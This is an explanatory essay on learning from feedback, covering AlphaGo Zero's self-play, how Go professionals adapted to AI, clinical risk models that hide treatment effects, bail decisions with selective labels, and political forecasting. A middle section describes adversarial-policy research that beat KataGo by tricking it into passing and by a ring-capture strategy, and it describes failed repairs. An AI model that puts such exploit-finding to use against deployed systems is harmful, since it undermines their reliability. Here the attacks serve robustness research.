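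1. A neural network takes in the position and its recent history. It outputs a probability for every possible move (p) and a value for the player about to move (v), from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A search improves on these proposals. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the score of every move on the line. The moves it visits most often receive the highest probabilities in a new set (π), which is usually much better than p.
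3. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result (z), +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The new network guides the search in the next games.

For each stored position, training reduces (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second is large when its proposed moves differ from those the search preferred. The third keeps the network's parameters (θ) small, which discourages it from memorising particular games.

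The result of the game is the only feedback that comes from outside the program. Facebook AI (2019) stresses this about ELF OpenGo, its own program of the same type, which has no teacher to point out which moves mattered. The search largely makes up for the lack of a teacher by giving the network a target for every move. The quality of those targets is limited by the network's evaluations, but these improve as game results accumulate.

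AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and included 29 million games.

### One result for two hundred moves

No professional could play that many games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) covers 30,995 official matches among 357 Korean professionals over six to eight years, an average of 20 to 30 a year for each player. At that rate, a fifty-year career would include at most about 1,500. Professionals also play practice games, but even ten a day for fifty years would make only about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero's first run passed that number in under three hours, if it played at a steady pace. Silver and colleagues observe that after three hours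 it was still greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner.

People therefore learn far more from each game, although the result gives them little information. The matches in Shin and colleagues' data lasted 216 moves on average, about 108 for each player. A superhuman program estimated that the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's own choice. That adds up to more than 350 points per player over a whole game. The winner has usually made enough mistakes to lose several times over, but the opponent has made more or worse ones. Half the moves lowered the probability by less than 1.7 points, so a minority of large errors accounts for much of the total loss, and the loser cannot tell from the result which moves those were.

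Professionals traditionally judged individual moves by going over games together and discussing what top players had done. But reviewers can only correct mistakes they recognise. If the whole profession misjudges an opening, its members will keep confirming the error to one another.

AlphaGo exposed some of these shared judgements. In an interview in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, recalls that its Move 37 shocked Go players so much that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

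### When players could see the evaluations

Shin and colleagues measured how professionals responded. For each of 1.3 million moves played between January 2014 and March 2020, they had Leela Zero, an open-source program, choose a move in the same position. They then subtracted the estimated chance of winning after the professional's move from the chance after the program's move. A difference of zero means the two moves were equally good by the program's estimate.

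Professionals gained access to AI in two stages. From March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's games, but these showed only the moves it had played. From October 2017 they could run Leela Zero and similar programs themselves, enter any position, and see the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move and how play might continue.

The average gap barely changed in the first stage and fell markedly in the second, including when the researchers compared each player with their own earlier record. Players improved in the first 50 moves but not visibly between moves 51 and 140. Professionals who could not study with the programs because they were doing military service did not improve.

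### Verdicts to learn from or moves to copy

The timing suggests that players needed an evaluation of each move, since their play had hardly improved even though AlphaGo's games had given them plenty of moves to copy. A speaker in Lantz's *go lives*, an interview about computer Go, gives a similar reason for the popularity of KataGo, a later open-source program. Earlier programs reported only a chance of winning, but KataGo also estimates the score in points. People judge a game by points, so players found KataGo easier to learn from.

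But the open-source programs also recommended a move for any position a player entered, which gave players far more moves to copy than AlphaGo's published games did. Players improved in the opening, where the same positions recur and memorising helps most. Silver says that professionals now study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played, and that these have become the norm in top competitions. In a magazine article quoted in a forum post by towforce (2026), Lee Sedol complains about players who copy moves "from an answer key". According to the same article, even leading players do not understand all of the programs' moves.

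Shin and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish learning from copying. When they applied it to a 13-year-old professional who admitted using a program during an online match in 2020, her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her others. They also scored moves with Leela Zero, which players used for study, so a player who adopted its mistakes would appear to have improved. The measure does capture some playing strength, since winners had smaller gaps than losers. Moves can be checked exactly only in special positions, such as the endgame puzzles on which Husna and Müller (2024) compared KataGo with a program that finds the perfect move.

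A high rate of agreement with a program is also hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. He could be remembering the move or using his own judgement, and some matches would occur even if he had never seen a program, because many positions have an obvious best move.

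Players soon reach positions that nobody has studied, so evidence from later in the game would count against pure copying. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another, and added up this "tension" over the first 200 moves. Total tension was fairly stable until 2007, then rose, peaked in 2016–2019 and settled above its old level. Among modern players, stronger ones play games with lower tension, so the rise is not simply a result of people getting better at Go.

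Tension describes a style of play. It began to rise eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were much weaker than professionals, so AI is unlikely to be the whole cause. Still, professionals now leave more of the board unsettled through the middle of the game, and they could hardly do that by reciting openings. This may also help explain why Shin and colleagues found no gain after move 50. If players now enter harder positions and lose no more per move than before, they may be playing better than the unchanged gap suggests.

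Cerioli and colleagues cite research linking exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves, and other research linking it with convergence on fewer patterns. The novelty may not have lasted. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, professionals at first departed from known opening sequences earlier and more often, but the disruption was modest and brief compared with four centuries of recorded play. Variety in openings had already peaked in the early 1980s, so AI did not start the decline.

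Players probably copied the programs' openings and also used their evaluations to correct their own judgement. Researchers could find out how much each contributed by showing some players only the programs' evaluations and others only the programs' moves, then testing both groups in unfamiliar positions.

### Weak play that beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learnt only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

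The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used. The researchers blocked this with a rule against passing too early and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best people. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

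The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learnt its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo had received a correct result for every game it played, but it had practised against itself. In the target setting, it may meet any opponent who follows the rules. This is Hogarth's case C, in which the learning setting covers only part of the target setting. Two copies of a strong program presumably rarely build such rings, so more self-play would add little experience of them. The gap mattered little until someone searched for it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang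 and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with two defences that were more ambitious. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program from scratch, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the success of ring attacks trained against each defence.

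| Defence | Tested by | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | Tseng and colleagues | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Tseng and colleagues | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | Tseng and colleagues | 65,536 | 78% |

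The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Still, KataGo seems to have learnt to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. When searching 512 positions per move, a version that had practised on ring positions also lost 91 percent of games to an unrelated attack in which it gave away two stones for no reason.

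Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and habits may never face one that exposes its misjudgments. But Tseng and colleagues tested only one alternative network, so they cannot rule out a more general limit of deep learning.

Work on smaller games suggests that self-play is more fragile in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) measures how often a newly trained opponent can beat a frozen program. Plain self-play held up best in a game without a cycle of strategies like the one in rock-paper-scissors, and a method that used a running average of past play helped where there was such a cycle. Go appears to contain one, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds self-play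 programs brittle in small poker games and several others, but its attacker removes some of the program's available actions, which no Go opponent can do.

Developers can broaden a program's training when they know what is missing from it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a special version of KataGo, meant for studying one famously hard Go problem, that started about 70 percent of its practice games from positions in that problem. The ring attack was harder to prepare for because nobody knew it existed.

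Human professionals had a similar difficulty before 2016. They learnt mostly from one another, and it took an outside opponent to expose some of their shared mistakes. But they had met a wide range of opponents, and they could learn from explanations. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo still lost to new versions of the attack after more than a year of extra training.

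## Doctors, judges and risk models: decisions that change or hide the outcome

When doctors and judges act on a prediction, they can change or hide the outcome that would have tested it. A doctor who thinks a patient is in danger treats her, which changes what happens to her. A judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous jails him, so nobody finds out what he would have done if released. These decisions also shape the records from which later doctors, judges and algorithms learn. By contrast, a Go program's estimate of who is winning has no effect on the final count, and both players can see the result of every finished game.

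### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared the methods in a 1997 paper. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the most accurate one was never used on patients.

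That method was the neural network, which achieved an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is here the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

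Another method produced rules that people could read. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but one rule assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

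The researchers assumed that the neural network had learnt the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing asthma patients from the records and retraining the network. But they could not inspect the network for similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learnt the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing only one weight.

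Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. This model scores each factor separately, along with a few pairs of factors, and displays the scores as graphs that a doctor can inspect and redraw. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. It also treated asthma as protective. It did the same with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. A missing blood test lowered the predicted risk too, apparently because doctors rarely ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, so the model had partly learnt doctors' judgments of their patients.

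This is a case E mismatch, in which a systematic "treatment" distorts what the learner observes. Its elements closely match those of the typhoid ward.

| Element | Typhoid ward | Pneumonia records |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Appearance of the tongue | History of asthma |
| What doctors did | Felt the tongue with unwashed hands | Sent the patient to intensive care |
| Effect on the outcome | Caused typhoid | Prevented deaths |
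| Lesson drawn | The tongue reveals early typhoid | Asthma lowers the risk of death |
| Missing comparison | The same patients, untouched | The same patients, without intensive care |
| Result of acting on the lesson | More typhoid, so the forecasts stay accurate | More deaths, so the forecasts become inaccurate |

The two cases differ in the last row. The physician could have gone on examining tongues for the rest of his career without seeing a forecast fail. If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, new records would eventually have contradicted the rule, but only because more of those patients would have died avoidable deaths.

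The typhoid physician misled himself, but the doctors who treated pneumonia were not misled, because they already knew from outside the records that asthma was dangerous. They acted on that knowledge, and the resulting records misled the algorithm. A new doctor who knew only how patients with asthma had fared could easily have drawn the same conclusion as the algorithm.

Whether the records mislead also depends on how they are used. In a talk titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer. The records are a kind environment for an insurer because they show what it wants to predict, which is how patients fare with the care they normally receive. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare without that care, so the same records are a wicked environment for it.

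### Accurate predictions that do harm

The asthma rule would have become less accurate once hospitals used it. Models that cause harm and remain accurate are more troubling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses such models mathematically.

Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds the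 treatment from the patients it would have helped.

The following table uses invented figures for 200 patients. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 percent among those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
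| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of two fractions. Here, they are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing tumours. Under the old policy, both fractions are 60/100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, they are 60/80 and 80/120, so the AUC rises to 0.71 and the model looks better, even though 20 more patients have died.

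Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better outlook. This policy can do harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, because some patients lose a treatment that may have helped them, but if it used to treat no one, some patients gain a treatment. The AUC can rise in either case, so a rise does not show whether the policy is harmful or beneficial. The result holds regardless of the model's accuracy on past records.

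A helpful model can also appear to fail. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into two equal groups, and without treatment 40 people in the high-risk group and 20 in the low-risk group would have heart attacks. Its AUC is 0.62. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have 20 heart attacks, so the AUC falls to 0.50, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

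Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model is no longer calibrated after its introduction, because only 20 percent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But the helpful heart-attack model also loses its calibration, because its high-risk patients now have half as many heart attacks as it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Each group of patients has either received the same treatment as before or switched to one that works equally well for them.

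When a model loses accuracy, hospitals often update it with new records. In the radiotherapy example, this would conceal the harm. The updated model would predict a 20 percent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would be accurate as long as the hospital refused to treat them.

These results come from proofs and simulations, and van Amsterdam and colleagues do not identify a hospital where such a model has harmed patients. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even when treatment effects were moderate. The closest practice they describe is in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid giving seemingly futile treatment to patients with a poor outlook. A score built from past survival cannot show that treatment would be futile, because that depends on how the same patients would fare with and without it.

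The same thing can happen to a doctor who doesn't use a model. If she withholds treatment from patients she considers hopeless, most of them will die, which will seem to confirm her judgement and make her more confident with each case.

### The defendants nobody can observe

In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants or hold them in jail until trial. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that this decision depends on predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Only released defendants have the chance to miss a court date, so the cases of those held in jail provide no outcome to learn from. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker selects which cases receive a "label", or known outcome.

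A judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial faces a case C mismatch, like the personnel manager who never hires low scorers. She has to decide about every defendant, but at best she learns how the ones she released behaved. She may hear about it if one of them commits a serious crime, but she will never find out that someone she jailed would have returned to court without trouble. A judge who is too strict therefore gets little evidence of it.

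An algorithm trained on court records has the same gap, and it also lacks information that judges have, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but the judge releases one and jails the other because of something she noticed. If she was right, the jailed defendant was the riskier of the two, and an algorithm that assumes he would have behaved like the released one will underestimate his risk.

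### Using lenient judges to test strict ones

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. The algorithm used only information the judge also had at the bail hearing. The researchers call the predicted outcome "crime", but in New York this mainly means failure to appear in court.

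To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on two facts about the courts. Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and the courts assign cases to them almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants on average. The lenient ones release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the records show how those people behaved after release.

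In an example of the comparison, again with invented figures, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks the lenient judges' 90 by risk and "jails" the ten with the highest scores, which leaves 80. If 12 of those 80 failed to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judges with the same number of releases. The researchers know all the outcomes because all 90 defendants really were released.

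This method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did, because it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the ten they jailed. It also counts the lenient judges' choice of whom to jail first as the algorithm's. If those judges are unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants from signs outside the records, the algorithm will look better than it is.

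Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated an algorithm that makes all the decisions, and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. These are the study's best-known figures, but they are less secure than the direct comparison because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They still found large gains after allowing for this problem.

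They also considered whether judges were pursuing a different goal. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime, or about racial inequity, might look inaccurate when researchers score her on failures to appear. But in the simulations every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. These two priorities therefore do not easily explain the judges' results.

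A later analysis of New York City judges reached a more cautious conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This does not contradict the earlier estimates, because it is a minimum share of judges and does not measure the harm their mistakes cause. But it is also consistent with most judges making no such mistakes.

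### Judges who override an algorithm

In many courts, judges now see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States that was among the first to introduce such an algorithm. Its judges must release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and arrests for new crimes. They often override the algorithm, jailing some defendants it rates as safe and releasing others it rates as risky.

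Angelova and colleagues asked whether each judge's overrides led to less misconduct than if the algorithm alone had released the same share of defendants. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people will match the algorithm at her own release rate, while one who predicts better than the algorithm will have less misconduct among the defendants she releases.

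They still had to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm, because judges had jailed some of the people it would have released. To do this, they extended the trend across judges who released different shares of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 10 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 11 percent. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 12 percent, which is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases exactly this group.

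Many studies that rely on differences in leniency assume, in effect, that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct and differ only in how strict they are. This method does not require that assumption, but the extended line must be accurate. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several ways of drawing the line, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants.

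On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of all judges could have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, as one would expect if experience on the bench teaches judges little about whom to release. The two groups also had similar demographics and political affiliations, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

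Both groups of judges used the information in the records in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the records alone. The successful judges made better decisions than this algorithm predicted for them, which suggests that the extra information helped them, while the other judges made worse decisions than predicted. In a survey about setting money bail, successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

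The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants whose records suggested low risk, even though there was no detectable change in misconduct to justify this. Selective labels may help explain why the habit persists, because the low-risk defendants jailed after such a vivid case have no chance to show that they would have been safe to release.

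Judges may also override an algorithm for reasons other than a different prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This result is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge expects to face for a decision. For example, she might worry less about blame if she can point to the algorithm's advice. Some decisions that look like poor predictions may therefore be attempts to avoid blame, although the public suffers the same misconduct or needless jailing.

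Better feedback can help people predict reoffending. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, with participants told immediately whether each answer was right. Algorithms beat people on three other datasets, by an especially large margin when participants received no immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better when both had more information about each defendant. The participants were not judges, but the version without feedback is closer to a judge's working conditions.

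### Who can repair the feedback

The cleanest solution is to assign treatment at random. If a hospital randomly gave radiotherapy to half its patients with fast-growing tumours, it would find that 40 percent of the treated patients survived six months, compared with 20 percent of the untreated ones. Random assignment is acceptable only when doctors are unsure which choice is better. A hospital could not, for example, send asthma patients home to find out how many would die. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise or change patients' care just to collect unbiased data.

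A hospital can often randomise access to the model instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, use the model and others do not. The researchers then compare how the two groups' patients fare, rather than how accurate the predictions were. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would reveal 20 extra deaths for every 200 patients. Comparing survival before and after a model is introduced is cheaper, but other changes in care could account for the difference.

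Causal models try to obtain the answer from existing records. An ordinary risk model predicts what will happen to a patient, while a causal model predicts what would happen with the treatment and without it. For patients with characteristics x, the quantity of interest is the difference between these predictions:

effect(x) = P(survival with treatment | x) − P(survival without treatment | x)

In the radiotherapy example, the treatment effect is 0 for slow-growing tumours and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for fast-growing ones. A hospital that treated the patients with the largest effect would choose those with fast-growing tumours, not the group the survival model selected.

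To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers need records of similar patients who did and did not receive it, and they need to know why doctors treated some and not others. A hospital that has treated everyone has no records of untreated patients. The asthma records have almost the same problem, because most of these patients went to intensive care and the few who did not were probably different in other ways. A more powerful algorithm cannot recover outcomes that nobody observed, so someone has to supply knowledge from elsewhere, as doctors do when they redraw the asthma graph. Doctors can correct only the errors they recognise, and even then they must guess how high to draw the graph.

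Courts assign bail cases almost at random to judges who differ in leniency, which unintentionally creates something close to a randomised trial. An individual judge cannot learn from it because she sees only her own cases. She could release a few defendants she would normally jail, but the public would bear the risk, and a few cases would teach her little. An analyst with the records of many judges can compare them, but cannot tell what defendants whom every judge would jail would have done if released. The court could then tell each judge how her results compare with those of colleagues who release the same share of defendants, though she would still not know which defendants she had been wrong to jail.

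The same gaps in the records therefore limit both people and algorithms. An algorithm trained on court data can draw on far more cases than any judge sees, which is its main advantage, but the pneumonia models had thousands of cases and still wrongly learnt that asthma was protective. People corrected the problem by using their knowledge of how doctors had made the earlier decisions, or by finding a source of chance variation in those decisions.

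Automation could remove that variation. If one algorithm with a fixed cutoff replaced all the judges in a city, no lenient judges would be left to release people like those it jailed, so the court couldn't see how such people behave when released. The court would have to create the variation deliberately, for example by releasing a random share of the defendants just above the cutoff. A court can program an algorithm to do this consistently and record each case, which would be hard to ask of a judge. But the court would have to accept that some of those defendants will commit crimes that jailing them would have prevented.

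## Political forecasters and forecasting systems: feedback that is clear but slow

Political forecasters rarely affect the events they predict. Giving a government a 30 percent chance of losing office neither brings it down nor hides the election result, so forecasters avoid the main problem facing doctors and judges. Their difficulty is that a result may take a year or ten years to arrive. If a forecast was vague, they can also reinterpret it once the result is known.

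### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts that he could score. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Over almost two decades they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, some for events up to ten years away. Typically, an expert divided 100 percent among three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

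Tetlock measured experts' calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always states the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave all three possible outcomes the same probability. Specialists did no better in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat most of the experts, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds outperformed those who explained everything with one big theory, but even they were less accurate than the best models.

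Kahneman and Klein conclude from these results that long-range political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

The thought experiment is persuasive about forecasts a century ahead, but much less so about forecasts for next year. Tetlock's own comparison also counts against the claim that political forecasting is impossible in general, since a rule that beats the experts must be using some regularity that they missed. And his experts had built their careers without anyone scoring their forecasts, so poor feedback may explain some of their failure.

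### Precise questions and Brier scores

A better test began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing groups, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer about 500 questions on world affairs. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, and each had a deadline and clear criteria for judging the outcome. For example, volunteers might forecast whether two countries' armies would exchange fire before 31 December, rather than whether tension between them would grow, which is too vague to score.

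The project used Brier scores. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the score is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80 percent:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

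(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. The second term doesn't depend on her skill. When the true probability is 80 percent, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.16. Nobody can observe p, so a poor score may reflect poor judgement or an unpredictable event. Tournaments address this by giving everyone the same questions, which makes the second term the same for all of them.

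### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project assigned volunteers at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year. The tutorial taught forecasters, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. In the first year, teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals.

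Each year the project also teamed up its best 2 percent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. About 70 percent kept that rank from one year to the next. Luck alone would have kept about 2 percent there, so much of the difference must have been skill, although working with other strong forecasters also helped. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

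These results rule out the broadest reading of Tetlock's earlier study, that nobody can forecast politics with skill. They are weaker evidence about how the skill arises. The volunteers saw their scores, but the experiments varied training and whether people worked together, not feedback. Selecting the top 2 percent identifies good forecasters but does not show that practice made them good.

The results also leave Kahneman and Klein's verdict on long-range forecasts largely intact. The validity of political cues depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government's popularity in any month correlates at 0.95 with its popularity the month before, and that older figures add no predictive information. Today's popularity then correlates at about 0.54 with popularity in a year and at about 0.002 with popularity in ten years. Some trends, such as population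 ageing, persist for much longer, but few questions about elections and wars depend on those alone. Tetlock and Gardner note that in the earlier study the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Few forecasts in between have been both precise and public. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and it later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally. The superforecasters' advantage may shrink over three years, or the experts' knowledge may have made up for it. With only 38 questions, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected.

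### Replaying the past

A person has to wait for the results, but an AI developer can use questions whose answers are already known. Reinforcement learning on such questions works as follows:

1. The developer takes a question that has resolved since the language model's training text ends, so that the model has not read the answer.
2. The model receives only news from before a chosen date and states a probability.
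3. A program compares the probability with what happened and computes a Brier score.
4. Training makes the kind of reasoning that led to good scores more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model in this way on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. On questions held out of training, it roughly matched the accuracy of o1, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and was better calibrated. At the Good Judgment Project's pace of 500 questions in four years, a person would need almost 900 years to learn the outcomes of that many questions.

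The number of questions matters because a single outcome is a crude measure of how good a forecast was. If an event with a true probability of 70 percent doesn't happen, training penalises a forecast of 70 percent even though it was exactly right. Such bad luck averages out over 100,000 questions, but it may not over the hundred or so that a volunteer answers in a year.

Developers can also test changes to a forecasting system on old questions without training the model further. Hindustan Times describes startups that give their system a snapshot of past information, change its instructions or sources, and see whether its forecast improves. They can then wipe its memory and try again. A human forecaster can't practise this way on an election whose result they remember.

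### How old questions mislead

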